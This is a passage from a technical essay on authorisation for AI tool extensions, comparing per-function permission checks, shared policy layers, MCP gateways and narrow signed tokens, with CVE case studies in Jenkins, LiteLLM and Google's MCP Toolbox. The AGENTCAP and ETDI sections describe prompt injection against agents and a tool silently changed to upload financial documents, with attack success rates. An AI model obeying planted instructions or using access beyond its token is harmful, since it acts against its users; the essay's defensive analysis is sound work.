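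Jenkins had similar omissions with milder results, seemingly in part because the user's identity stayed with the request. When triggerBuild looked up a job, the code could still check whether that user was allowed to see it. Grackle's backend could not make the equivalent check because it received the same powerful key every time. A developer who puts checks in individual tools should therefore also pass the caller's identity to the code behind them, so that one missing check does not remove the only protection.

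### When a developer forgets

The most serious objection to the pattern is that it fails open. If a developer forgets the check, the call succeeds. A tool added behind an "administrator only" gate, as in AI Engine from version 2.8.4, at least starts with some protection.

The risk of a missing check grows with the number of functions. In December 2026, the documentation for Jenkins' MCP plugin listed 23 built-in tools. If a developer forgets the check in 1 function out of 100, the chance that at least one of 23 tools lacks it is 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. If the developer forgets it in 1 out of 20, the chance is about 69%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes omissions are independent. In practice, omissions probably cluster, because the same person tends to write several tools in one sitting from the same template.

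Missing permission checks are common among reported faults. They account for 6 of the 20 CVE numbers in the October 2025 Jenkins advisory and 9 of the 28 in the June 2026 one, most of them in plugins that have nothing to do with AI. These figures don't show what share of functions lack a check, because advisories count only the faults that somebody found. Eight of the nine in June were in small functions that list options, validate a form or test a connection. Developers may not think of these as actions, but some of them could expose stored credentials. In 9 of the 15 cases across both advisories, the same functions also lacked protection against forged requests, which suggests that their developers hadn't considered that an outsider might call them.

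Code review can catch a missing permission check, but only if the reviewer notices its absence. In Grackle, two tools lacked the check even though a third tool in the same file had it. Software can help find such omissions. Beck (2020) explains in *First results from using GitHub CodeQL to discover security vulnerabilities in Jenkins* that many faults in Jenkins plugins resemble one another but are specific to Jenkins, so general-purpose scanners miss them. Beck, then Jenkins' security officer, wrote custom rules to find them, and the November 2020 advisory was the first to include the results.

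When Daniel Beck publicly released the scanning rules in 2022, they mostly covered problems specific to Jenkins, such as unprotected web methods, the functions that Jenkins exposes at web addresses. MCP tools are ordinary functions with a different label, so a scanner that looks for web methods would miss them unless someone wrote a new rule. A new route to a function can therefore bypass both the old permission check and the old scanner. According to Jenkins, the scan shows new findings when a developer proposes a change, but by default only some findings make the automated check fail.

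A warning also doesn't identify which permission the developer should require. In *Correct permission checks to add*, a post to Jenkins' developer forum, Van Holder (2022) describes adding checks to a plugin after running the scan. Van Holder chose a generic "configure" permission, and a user who was allowed to configure jobs then got an error. Van Holder complains that Jenkins' permissions are "rather hard to discover". Beck replied that plugins should never check the generic permissions and recommended the one for jobs. This weakens the claim that a function's author knows which permission it needs. The author knows what the function does but may not know what the host calls the matching permission.

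Such a mistake can also give users access they should not have. The June 2026 advisory includes a Jenkins plugin for the code-hosting service Gitee that checked permissions incorrectly. Users with a general permission to configure jobs could list the IDs of stored credentials even if they could not configure any particular job. The fixed version requires the Overall/Administer permission.

Van Holder also asked for a way to mark a function as needing no permission, so that the scanner would stop flagging harmless ones. Beck called the lack of such a marker a known limitation and said that harmless functions are very difficult to distinguish from those that need protection. With a marker, the host could refuse to load any function whose developer has declared neither a permission nor "none". A forgotten check would then cause an error on the developer's own machine.

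Jenkins' MCP plugin lets a developer list permissions in a tool's declaration, then hides the tool from callers who hold none of them and rejects their calls. But the list is optional, and the first sample tool in the documentation has neither a list nor a check in its body, so a developer who copies it starts with an unprotected tool. The list also covers only server-wide permissions, because the plugin reads it without any information about which job the caller will name. Three of the four faulty tools needed a permission check on a particular job. The fourth, getStatus, needed to hide one part of its answer, but a list would have hidden the whole tool. So even a compulsory list could not have replaced the checks that Jenkins added, though it might have prompted the developers to think about them.

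Tests can cover cases that the declaration cannot. For triggerBuild, a developer could create an account with Item/Read but not Item/Build, call the tool from it, and confirm that no build starts. A similar test for each of the other three Jenkins tools would have exposed its fault before release. A developer who forgets the check may also forget the test, so the test suite can fetch the plugin's list of tools and fail if any tool has no test from an account that should be refused.

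## A shared layer that decides before any function runs

Jenkins' developers repaired their four MCP tools one at a time, and those repairs would not stop somebody from adding a fifth tool without a permission check. Alternatively, a shared layer can decide whether to allow each call before the function runs, using a written policy and denying anything the policy does not allow (default deny). Unlike a single check at the entry point, this layer considers which function the caller wants. If a developer adds a function and forgets about permissions, nobody can run it, and the developer finds out on the first try.

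### A policy for the example site

Access-control specialists split a permission check between two pieces of code. The policy decision point decides whether a request is allowed, such as a Subscriber's request to create a user. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call, gets that decision, and allows or blocks the call. Both can be in the same program, or the decision point can be a separate policy engine, such as the open-source Open Policy Agent, that several applications share.

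For the example plugin, the policy takes five lines:

```
default:         deny
read_post:       allow Subscriber, Editor, Administrator
edit_post:       allow Editor, Administrator
create_user:     allow Administrator
change_setting:  allow Administrator
```

The enforcement point is about as short:

```
function call_tool(request, tool, arguments):
    user = identify_user(request)
    if policy_allows(user, tool) is not true:
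        return error("You may not use this tool")
    return run(tool, arguments)
```

The policy allows 7 pairs by name and refuses the other 5 without listing them, so it decides all 12 correctly. If the plugin later gains a function for deleting posts and nobody updates the policy, it will refuse all three new pairs, and an Administrator will probably complain the same day.

The third line tests for "is not true" rather than "is false" so that the call fails if the policy engine crashes or returns nothing. With "is false", an outage of the policy engine would let every call through. The drawback of the safer wording is that an outage stops every tool, including the harmless ones.

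### WordPress makes the check compulsory

The code that runs permission callbacks in WordPress' REST API is an enforcement point, but it allows access by default when it should deny it. It treats an address with no callback as public, so a developer who forgets or misspells the callback opens the function to the whole internet (WordPress, 2020). This had happened several times, and WordPress called the possible results "catastrophic". Version 5.5 added a warning for the developer but left the address open.

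The Abilities API, which WordPress (2025) introduced in version 6.9 partly for AI agents, is stricter. An ability is a function that a plugin registers along with a description of its inputs and outputs and a permission callback. On each call, WordPress validates the input, runs the permission callback, runs the function and validates the output. WordPress' *PHP reference* lists the callback as required, and WordPress does not register an ability with invalid arguments, so a developer who forgets the check normally ends up with a missing ability instead of an open one. A developer who wants no check has to explicitly name a built-in function that always returns true, which is similar to the marker Van Holder wanted for Jenkins.

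Permission checks are now enforced in one shared place, but each ability's developer still writes the required callback that decides who may run it, and can write it badly. Among the reference's own examples, one callback admits everyone and another admits any logged-in user. Little could go wrong there, because those two abilities only read the site's basic details and check whether a post is published. But a developer who copied the second callback into an ability that edits accounts would recreate AI Engine's 2025 flaw.

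WordPress' developers are moving more of the decision into the shared code. WPSeek's *abilities-api.php*, a daily copy of WordPress' development source, shows a new list, marked for version 7.2, of the capabilities that every call to an ability requires. WordPress checks each capability before it runs the callback, which then only has to handle conditions that depend on the input. The list is much easier to audit than fifty small functions because a script can print it. However, an ability can replace WordPress' standard code with its own class, and WordPress does not require a callback or a list for those abilities.

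### Rules for a whole site

Since version 7.1, a site can also apply its own rules to abilities from every plugin. WordPress (2026) describes a filter that receives the result of each permission check and can change it. An owner could use it to require administrator access for any ability that deletes records. In another example from WordPress (2026), a second new filter rejects a message if the recipient's address is outside a given domain. A similar argument-level check could stop the example site's membership secretary from creating Administrators.

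If the permission filter returns true, the call goes ahead even if the ability's own callback refused it. WordPress's sample code avoids this by passing existing refusals through unchanged and ignoring every ability except the one it is meant for. A plugin author who leaves out those lines and returns only whether the caller can edit posts replaces the permission rule of every ability on the site with that one test. It would have been safer to let the filter refuse calls but not override refusals.

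A third filter runs before the permission check and can end the call with a ready-made result, in which case neither the ability's permission callback nor its function runs. WordPress suggests caching as one use, but a poorly designed cache could give a Subscriber a report prepared for an Administrator. WordPress advises developers to use this filter only for narrow decisions that do not depend on the caller's permissions.

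A shared path helps most clearly with logging. WordPress 7.1 runs a hook at the start of every call to an ability, including calls that it later refuses. One short piece of code can therefore record each time a Subscriber tries an administrator's function. With separate checks, each would need its own logging code. Because the hook runs before the decision, the log also needs a later hook to tell refusals from successes. The first hook also receives the raw input, which may contain passwords, and WordPress warns against storing all of it.

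An ability can also carry a "public" flag, which makes it available to AI agents and other outside programs. WordPress (2026) warns developers that the flag is not a security boundary and that an ability needs a permission check with or without it. WordPress' command-line tool, for instance, lists all abilities regardless of their flags.

### Jupyter's default authoriser

Jupyter Server, which lets people write and run code in a browser, separates the two questions more cleanly than WordPress does. According to Jupyter, an identity provider first establishes who is calling. An authoriser then receives the user, an action and a resource, such as files or terminals, and returns true or false. The action is "read" for requests that fetch data, "write" for requests that change data, or "execute" for connections to a terminal or a running program. An extension can define its own resources and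 so come under the same policy as the server.

The default authoriser, listed in Jupyter's code reference as AllowAllAuthorizer, returns true for every logged-in user. This is harmless on a laptop with one user. On a shared server, it gives little extra access to people who may execute code, since they can usually do everything else by running a program. But a research group that wants to limit some members to reading files has to write its own authoriser.

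Even then, Jupyter Server calls the authoriser only for handlers (functions that answer web requests) that a developer has marked "@authorized". An extension author who uses the similar "@authenticated" marker gets only a login check. Since version 2.13, a server's owner can require a login for every handler that a developer has not explicitly marked as open. This setting provides default deny for authentication, but authorisation still depends on developers remembering to add "@authorized".

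### What MCP requires of a server

A developer who turns an extension into an MCP server gets only part of a shared layer from the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional and covers only servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment instead.

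Web-based MCP servers that support authorisation must validate each token, confirm that the authorisation server issued it for them specifically, and reject any token that fails either check. If a token is invalid or expired, the server returns error 401 to signal that the client should obtain a new one.

The rules on scopes leave much more open. If a token lacks a scope that the call needs, the server should return error 403 and name the required scopes, and the client can then ask the user to approve a broader token. The OAuth draft that MCP builds on requires a server to check that a token has the appropriate scope, but the server's developer decides which scopes exist, which tool needs which, and whether the values in the call make a difference. A server with no defined scopes could follow these rules and still let a Subscriber's token call all four example tools.

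MCP's November 2025 revision already based authorisation on OAuth 2.1, with the MCP server checking tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 changes mostly concern how clients obtain tokens. The release announcement lists a check on which authorisation server sent a reply and a ban on reusing a client's credentials with a different authorisation server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These changes make tokens harder to steal or mix up, but they do not affect what a genuine token may do.

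The end of MCP's own sessions affects permission checks more directly, because a server that used to examine the caller's token once, when a session opened, now has to examine it on every call. Hyrax (2026), a vendor of code-scanning software, expects developers to make mistakes when they move such checks. Akamai, a security company, welcomes the end of session hijacking but concludes that developers are now entirely responsible for building the security boundaries. That seems a little overstated given the firm rules on tokens, but it fairly describes the rules on tools.

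### A gateway in front of many servers

A company that uses thirty MCP servers from thirty developers can't rewrite them all, but it can put a gateway in front of them. A gateway is a program that receives every call, applies the company's policy and forwards the calls it allows. The July revision makes this easier by requiring web requests to name the tool in a header, a labelled line before the message body, so the gateway can decide without reading the body. The 12-pair policy depends on just the caller and the tool's name, so a gateway could enforce it even for a plugin whose developer checks only the login.

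The request body also names the tool, and that name must match the one in the header. Otherwise the gateway might approve one tool and the server run another. According to Hyrax, servers must reject requests in which the header and body differ, so the gateway depends on each server behind it to make this check. The number of a post or the amount of a payment appears only in the body, so a gateway that reads only these headers can make only function-level decisions.

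A gateway also protects only the traffic that goes through it. If an MCP server behind it still accepts direct connections, a user with a valid token can bypass the policy.

GitHub combines a gateway with other restrictions in its setup for AI agents that work on software projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP. An allow-list in the gateway determines which tools an agent can see. The MCP server behind the gateway is read-only, and a separate job with its own permissions handles the agent's writes. A mistake in the allow-list might show an agent something it should not see, but the read-only server would still prevent it from changing anything.

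Many gateways hold credentials for the services behind them, so they are in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Model Context Protocol (2025) warns about one form of this problem. A proxy server may use a single identity with an outside service, whichever AI application is connecting through it. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may skip the consent page the next time, and an application the user never approved can gain access to the user's data. To prevent this, MCP's guidance requires the proxy to obtain the user's consent for each application.

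### The check that three older versions skipped

MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source server from Google, gives AI applications tools for querying databases. Its design for checking permissions was sound. The configuration could list the scopes each tool required, and the server was supposed to compare that list with the caller's token before running the tool.

NVD's *CVE-2026-11719 Detail* reports that only some of the server's code enforced the scopes. The Toolbox had a separate handler for each MCP version it supported. The handler for the November 2025 version enforced the scopes, but those for November 2024, March 2025 and June 2025 did not. A client with a read-only token could therefore run tools meant for administrators, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719*, a June 2026 advisory. Because the client chooses the protocol version, it could avoid the permission check by choosing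 an older one. Kodem's *CVE-2026-11719* gives 1.4.0 as the fixed version.

In Jenkins, a new route to old data lacked the check that the old route had. The Toolbox had the reverse problem, with the check on its newest route but not on the three older ones, so tests that used only the newest version would have passed. The policy was in one place, but each of the server's four handlers had to enforce it separately. A check at the point where they all hand over to the tool would have needed only one copy.

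Many clients will be slow to move to the July revision, so developers will have to support several versions for some time and repeat their permission tests for each. The example plugin has five forbidden pairs and four supported versions, so its tests must include 20 calls that the server should refuse.

### Four faults in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used gateway between applications and language models, and it also handles calls to MCP tools. It checks its callers' keys and manages credentials for the services behind it. It also has its own users and roles, and a missing role check in LiteLLM affects everything the gateway controls.

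LiteLLM (2026) reports that CVE-2026-35029 arose because the function for changing the gateway's configuration did not check the caller's role. Any logged-in user could change the settings, and from there might read files on the server, take over an administrator's account or run code. The fix requires the caller to be a proxy administrator. NVD's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* lists versions before 1.83.0 as affected.

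According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47102* (2026), LiteLLM had an object-level check that limited users to editing their own accounts, but no argument-level check on which fields they could change. Users could therefore change their own role and become proxy administrators. AI Engine's tool for updating users had led to the same result a year earlier.

The other two faults were in the part of the gateway that identifies callers. Averlon's *CVE-2026-59822* describes an OAuth fallback at LiteLLM's MCP endpoint. When the check of a caller's key failed, the fallback could replace the failure with an empty identity and let the request continue to the tools. CVE-2026-42208 was more severe, rated 9.8 out of 10. Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208* reports that the code that looked up a caller's key mixed the caller's text into a database query, so an outsider could read the gateway's database and access the credentials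 it managed.

| Fault | What was wrong | Who could use it | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | No role check on configuration changes | Any logged-in user | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Unsafe database query in the key check | Anyone | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-47102 | No limit on the account fields a user could change | Users able to reach the account-update function | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Failed key check replaced by an empty identity | Anyone | 1.84.0 |

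Of the four cases, only the first is simply a missing role check. The two that anyone could exploit without an account came from features essential to a gateway. The cases show how much one fault can expose, because an organisation that puts thirty servers behind a gateway also puts their credentials in one database. They don't show that gateways fail more often than other software, since a popular product attracts more people looking for faults.

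### One place to check, one place to fail

If each of the 23 tools in Jenkins' MCP plugin has a separate permission check, and each check has a 1% chance of being missing or wrong, an average of 23 × 0.01 = 0.23 tools will be exposed. A shared layer with a 1% chance of failing will also expose an average of 0.23 tools if its failure exposes all 23.

Both designs expose the same number of tools on average. With separate checks, there is about a 21% chance that at least one tool is exposed, and it will usually be only one. With the shared layer, there is a 1% chance that all of them are. The most dangerous tool, such as one that can create administrators, has a 1% chance of being exposed either way. An attacker who needs only that tool gains nothing from the other 22, so the common objection that a shared layer puts everything at risk at once is weaker than it sounds for the worst kind of fault.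 The objection is stronger for a database server, where each additional tool may expose more data.

So the choice depends mostly on whether the shared layer is less likely to fail than an ordinary check. There are good reasons to expect this of a layer inside the host platform. Every call runs the same code, so people soon notice a fault that wrongly refuses them, and under default deny a forgotten rule doesn't grant access. WordPress' layer also needs no login or credential store beyond the site's own. A gateway has to add both, along with its own administrators, and LiteLLM had faults in all three. A gateway is therefore a poor substitute when a developer can use a layer in the host, but it may be the only way for a company to impose a policy on servers it can't change.

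A developer can use both a shared layer and a check inside the function. The second check can then cover particular posts and accounts, which a five-line policy doesn't describe. If each check fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 calls. But the failures are not always independent, because both checks usually rely on the same record of the user's role, which a fault like CVE-2026-47102 lets an attacker change.

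## Permission carried in the token

A shared layer can refuse a call, but the extension behind it may still hold a credential for everything the user can do. Designers of capability systems, the operating-system tradition that Hardy favoured, argue that an extension should never receive a user's whole session. They would instead give it a credential that permits only a named action on a named object for a short time, because an extension cannot be tricked into using access it does not have.

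### A cookie and a narrow token

On the example site, an Editor's session cookie works for every function open to Editors and every post they may edit, until it expires or the Editor logs out. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) calls such credentials "pure bearer tokens" because they give unconditional authority to whoever holds them, and adds that cookies are easy to steal.

Suppose that at 14:00 the Editor asks an AI application to correct a spelling mistake in post 17. The host could give the plugin this token instead of the cookie:

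```
issued by:  example.org
user:       editor-42
acting:     writing-assistant
valid at:   example.org/plugin
action:     edit_post
object:     post 17
expires:    14:10
signature:  (made with the host's key)
```

The signature stops anyone from changing the post number in the token from 17 to 18. A thief who copies the token can edit one post for at most ten minutes. The action field supports a function-level check, and the object field supports an object-level check. The host could also add a field that limits the arguments.

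How much protection a narrow token gives depends on where the plugin runs. An ordinary WordPress plugin has the same database access as the site itself, so a narrow token does not restrict it. A separate MCP server that can change posts only through requests to the host is limited to what its token allows.

### Trading the session for a narrower token

OAuth already has a standard for this step. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange, in which a program gives an authorisation server one token and asks for another. A host could use it as follows:

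1. The browser sends its cookie to the host, which finds the Editor's account and creates an internal token that represents the Editor.
2. The host sends this token to the authorisation server, names the plugin as the target and asks for permission to edit post 17. It can add a second token that identifies the AI application.
3. The authorisation server validates the tokens and looks up whether this Editor may edit post 17. It would refuse a Subscriber.
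4. The authorisation server issues the narrow token and tells the host how long it will last. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The host gives the narrow token to the plugin and keeps the cookie to itself.

Whoever runs the authorisation server has to write the rule that refuses a Subscriber, because the standard does not supply it. The server should also verify which program is requesting the exchange. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, someone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

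A plugin may need a further exchange when it calls another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing on the token it received from the client, so the server must get a separate token for the other service.

### Binding the token to one server

If a token works at two plugins, either plugin can use it to call the other in the user's name. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) addresses this with resource indicators. When requesting a token, the client includes the address of the server it will use the token with, and the authorisation server writes that address into the token as its audience. Other servers should then reject the token.

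A token for several servers can also grant more access than the user wanted. If a client asks for the scopes "calendar" and "contacts" at two servers, the token grants both scopes at both servers, four permissions when the user probably wanted two. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage one server per token. Where many customers share a system, they also advise including the customer's part of the address. On a WordPress network, that would stop a token for one customer's site from working on another's.

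MCP clients must name the MCP server in every token request, even if the authorisation server doesn't support this. In that case, the token may have no audience, and an MCP server that checks the audience has to reject it. A developer may be tempted to remove the audience check to get the connection working. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both the server's name in the request and the audience check, though it gives no count.

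### Letting the holder narrow it

Token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server each time somebody wants a narrower token. With a macaroon, the holder can add restrictions without asking anyone. The method uses HMAC, a keyed hash like the one in the WordPress cookie, and makes each result the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(host's secret key, token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = edit_post")
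s2 = HMAC(s1, "post = 17")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:10")
```

The host gives the AI application a macaroon ending in s1 that lets it edit any post the Editor may edit. The application adds the post number and the time limit, calculates s2 and s3 itself, and gives the plugin the token number, the three restrictions and s3. The plugin can add a fourth restriction, but it can't remove "post = 17" because it would need s1, which nobody can recover by reversing the hash. When the plugin presents the macaroon, the host repeats the calculation from its secret key, compares the result with s3 and tests every restriction.

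A restriction can also require proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in there. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only a service with the secret key can verify a macaroon, though they outline a public-key variant that avoids this. A plugin with the key could create a macaroon for anything, so having the host verify each one is safer.

### AGENTCAP's token for each approved call

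*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies the capability idea to AI agents. The system sits between an agent and its MCP servers and is meant to stop prompt injection, in which text planted in an email or web page leads the model to make a call the user never wanted.

The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine then checks seven conditions: the system has not shut the agent off, the agent's trust score is high enough, the tool is in the catalogue, the policy allows the purpose, sensitive values have a trusted source, the agent already holds any prerequisite tokens, and the new token would not complete a forbidden combination. If all seven are met, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action and resource. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

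In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold a token for reading the balance, and the recipient cannot come solely from untrusted text. An agent may delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but it cannot change the token's action or resource, or increase its lifetime or number of calls.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones in banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack.

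| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeded, without → with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed, without → with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without an attack, AGENTCAP reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each check had a median time below 0.2 milliseconds.

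These are large reductions, but each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tools and tasks, an advantage that a site owner would lack, though they froze the AgentDojo policies before the tests. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either needed only a text reply, which never reaches a tool, or exploited values and fields that the policy left unprotected.

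The trust score could also be a nuisance. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal reduces it by 30%, while each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The sample policy requires 0.8 for sending money. A refusal at the starting score lowers it to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can send money again.

AGENTCAP's tokens identify an agent but do not record the user's role, so the benchmark results don't measure whether the system would stop a Subscriber from calling an administrator's function. To stop that call, the policy would have to take the role into account.

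### ETDI's signed tool definitions

Users also need some assurance that the tools they approve won't change later. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that asks to use the internet and change the desktop. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider changes the code so the tool also uploads financial documents. The tool's name and version stay the same, so the user sees no new permission request.

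Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the provider signs a definition containing the tool's description, inputs, version and required permissions. The AI application verifies the signature, stores a hash of the approved definition and asks the user to approve the definition again if it changes. The definition can also state which permissions the tool's caller should have. On the example site, the definition of "create user" could require an administrator's scope.

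A signature shows who published the definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code behind it behaves as described. ETDI lets a provider include a hash of the tool's programming interface, which would expose some changes, but the wallpaper tool's provider could add the upload without changing the interface or the definition. To prevent that, something outside the tool has to enforce the permissions the tool declared. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine to do this, and recognise that somebody would have to certify that servers and clients consult it.

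### In production and on paper

Token exchange is the most established of these methods. When it became a standard, the blog self-issued.info reported that Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce were already using the pattern in production. Resource indicators are also a published standard, and MCP requires them.

Macaroons are in production at Fly.io, a cloud company that calls itself the internet's largest user of them. According to its *Operationalizing Macaroons*, the token system had gone more than a year without an incident that needed staff to step in. An attacker who takes over one of Fly.io's physical servers gets only the tokens used on that server. But Madden (2024) notes that macaroons have no formal standard, so a host and a plugin from different developers would have to agree on the details themselves.

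ETDI and AGENTCAP are research systems, and neither paper describes use by a real organisation. Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype of ETDI in a modified MCP software kit but report no measurements. AGENTCAP has benchmark results.

### A token that nobody reads

If the plugin's edit function verifies the signature and then edits whichever post the caller names, a token for post 17 will also work for post 18. Real extensions have had similar flaws. AI Engine 3.4.9 let anyone with a valid OAuth token use administrators' tools, and three of the four protocol handlers in Google's MCP Toolbox ignored the scopes that the fourth enforced.

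The software kits leave part of this work to developers. *Atlas survey* (2026), a developer's notes, describes how MCP's official TypeScript kit validates a token and passes its scopes to the tool's code. The developer then has to make every tool check that those scopes permit what it is about to do, and has to add the audience check separately.

A narrow token alone does not solve the problem of a forgotten permission check. Hardy's capabilities did, because the operating system would not write to a file without the right reference, even if the compiler's programmer had forgotten a check. A host can come close to this by running the plugin as a separate program with no database access of its own and requiring a suitable token for every change. The host then compares the token with the post being changed, so even a plugin that lacks a check can do no more than the token permits. AGENTCAP's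 gateway works on the same principle.

### Who chooses the scopes

The authorisation server needs the same 12-pair table that any other design needs, and someone has to translate it into scopes. If a developer defines only "read" and "write" scopes and gives Editors both, Editors can also create users and change settings. Two of the 12 pairs are then wrong, even though every tool reads its token correctly.

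Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a token's permissions can grow over time. A client that needs a broader token should request the missing scope plus all the scopes it requested before. This keeps the user from losing permissions halfway through a task. However, if an Administrator's AI application reads a post, edits it and then changes one setting, it ends up with a token that allows all three actions.

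Scopes can also be too narrow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran their policy checker on a customer-service policy with eight capabilities and found that no agent could delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. They also compared AGENTCAP with Progent, a system in which a language model writes the policy for each task. On AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o completed 68.04% of tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AGENTCAP, partly because Progent's policies blocked legitimate values that the policy-writing model had not predicted.

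A host that wants narrow tokens should restrict them before issuing them, because users probably won't do it themselves. Fly.io's customers can narrow their own macaroon tokens but rarely do, and most of the benefit has come from restrictions that the company's engineers add internally.

### Taking a token back

A host can end an ordinary session by deleting its record, and the next request with the session's cookie fails. A signed token may need no lookup, which makes it quick to verify but hard to cancel. If the site demotes the Editor at 14:02, the token for post 17 still works until 14:10 unless the plugin also checks the account. Revoking a token also does not automatically revoke the tokens a program obtained from it through token exchange.

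Short lifetimes limit the damage a token can do. Fly.io, which may need to revoke tokens whenever a user logs out, also keeps a list of revoked token numbers, and one entry cancels every macaroon derived from that number. Caches handle more than 98% of its verifications without querying the central database, so its software regularly fetches new revocations and removes those tokens from the caches. If the software can't fetch updates for too long, it empties the cache. A revoked token might still work briefly between updates, and Fly.io has to run a database that signed tokens were supposed to make less necessary.

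A simpler remedy for a WordPress plugin is to treat the token as an upper limit and also call current_user_can(), so that the edit goes ahead only if the token covers post 17 and the Editor still has permission to edit it. This takes one lookup and closes the eight-minute gap.

### Too many consent screens

If each employee must approve each server separately, a company with 500 employees and 30 MCP servers needs up to 15,000 consent screens. Model Context Protocol calls repeated prompts one of the biggest pain points for companies, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the standard arrangement scales poorly in large organisations. Tired users may also approve things they haven't read. That matters because *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes human approval as the main, and often the only, defence against the risks of AI agents.

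Narrow tokens need not require more approval screens. A user could approve "edit my posts" once, and the host could then issue a token for each post without prompting the user again. But if the AI application can obtain a token for any post, narrow tokens protect against theft and careless plugins but much less against an application that requests a token for the wrong post.

Companies can now remove the screens. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in. According to Model Context Protocol, the provider signs a short-lived statement that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular client, and the client exchanges the statement for an access token. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026) identifies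 the first step as an RFC 8693 token exchange. Adopters include Anthropic and Microsoft. Okta (2026), which sells identity services, announced a beta programme that connects Claude to seven applications, including Asana and Figma.

The Agentic AI Foundation considers individual consent the wrong model for companies, while Model Context Protocol still calls it ideal for consumer applications, where people control their own data. An administrator does know better than an employee which servers the company trusts. However, the signed statement covers access to a server and does not specify which of its tools the employee may use.

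## How many extensions check each call, and how to find out

The argument for a shared layer or a narrow token depends partly on the belief that extension developers often leave out permission checks. We can't tell from advisories how often this happens, because they list only the faults people have found.

### A count of 6,137 MCP servers

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of 6,137 MCP servers, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript, to see whether each server checks the caller on every call or lets later callers use an authorisation that an earlier user obtained. For example, a server is a confused deputy if it logs in to Slack with its owner's credentials when it starts and then posts messages for anyone who can reach it.

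The team built a program called MCPAuthChecker, which works in three steps:

1. It finds where a tool call starts to execute. An MCP request names a tool, and each server has its own code for finding the matching function, so the program searches for seven common ways of registering tools.
2. It follows the function calls from that point to any sensitive action, such as running a system command or reading a file, and looks for an authorisation check on the way. It also records whether the check runs on every call or only once, and whether the result depends on who is calling.
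3. If a tool has authorisation code but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server, calls the tool and records whether the call succeeds.

Huang and colleagues compared the program's list of tools with a manual check of 100 randomly chosen projects. They also report error rates for the later stages.

| Task | Python: missed / false alarms | JavaScript and TypeScript: missed / false alarms |
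|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 5.92% / 7.40% | 0.00% / 8.04% |
| Finding authorisation checks | 7.70% / 4.20% | 9.90% / 4.80% |
| Finding sensitive actions | 6.00% / 9.00% | 4.00% / 8.00% |

The middle row matters most. The program can make a server look worse than it is by missing a real check, or better by mistaking other code for one. Missed checks are about twice as common, and the third step doesn't correct them because it runs only on tools where the program has already found some authorisation code. The headline figure may therefore be a little too high.

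### What the 46.4% contains

MCPAuthChecker judged 2,846 servers insecure, or 46.4% of the collection. Huang and colleagues divide the faults into three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | The server enforces authorisation correctly on each call | 2,554 |
| AuthNone | No authorisation check before or during the call | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | One check, for example at start-up, with a stored result that covers all later calls | 242 |
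| AuthRuntime | Checks while the server runs, but they rely on state in memory or cover calls inconsistently | 1,639 |

The secure and insecure servers total 5,400, which leaves 737 unclassified. Of the classified servers, 52.7% are insecure. The share for the whole collection could be anywhere from 46.4%, if all 737 are secure, to 58.4%, if all are insecure.

The counts for the three insecure classes add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than the number of insecure servers. Some servers therefore belong to more than one class, probably because the classes describe tools while the table counts servers, and one server can have tools of several kinds. AuthNone is the easiest class to interpret and covers about 24% of the classified servers. AuthRuntime is larger but harder to interpret, since a "partial" check may be adequate for a harmless tool.

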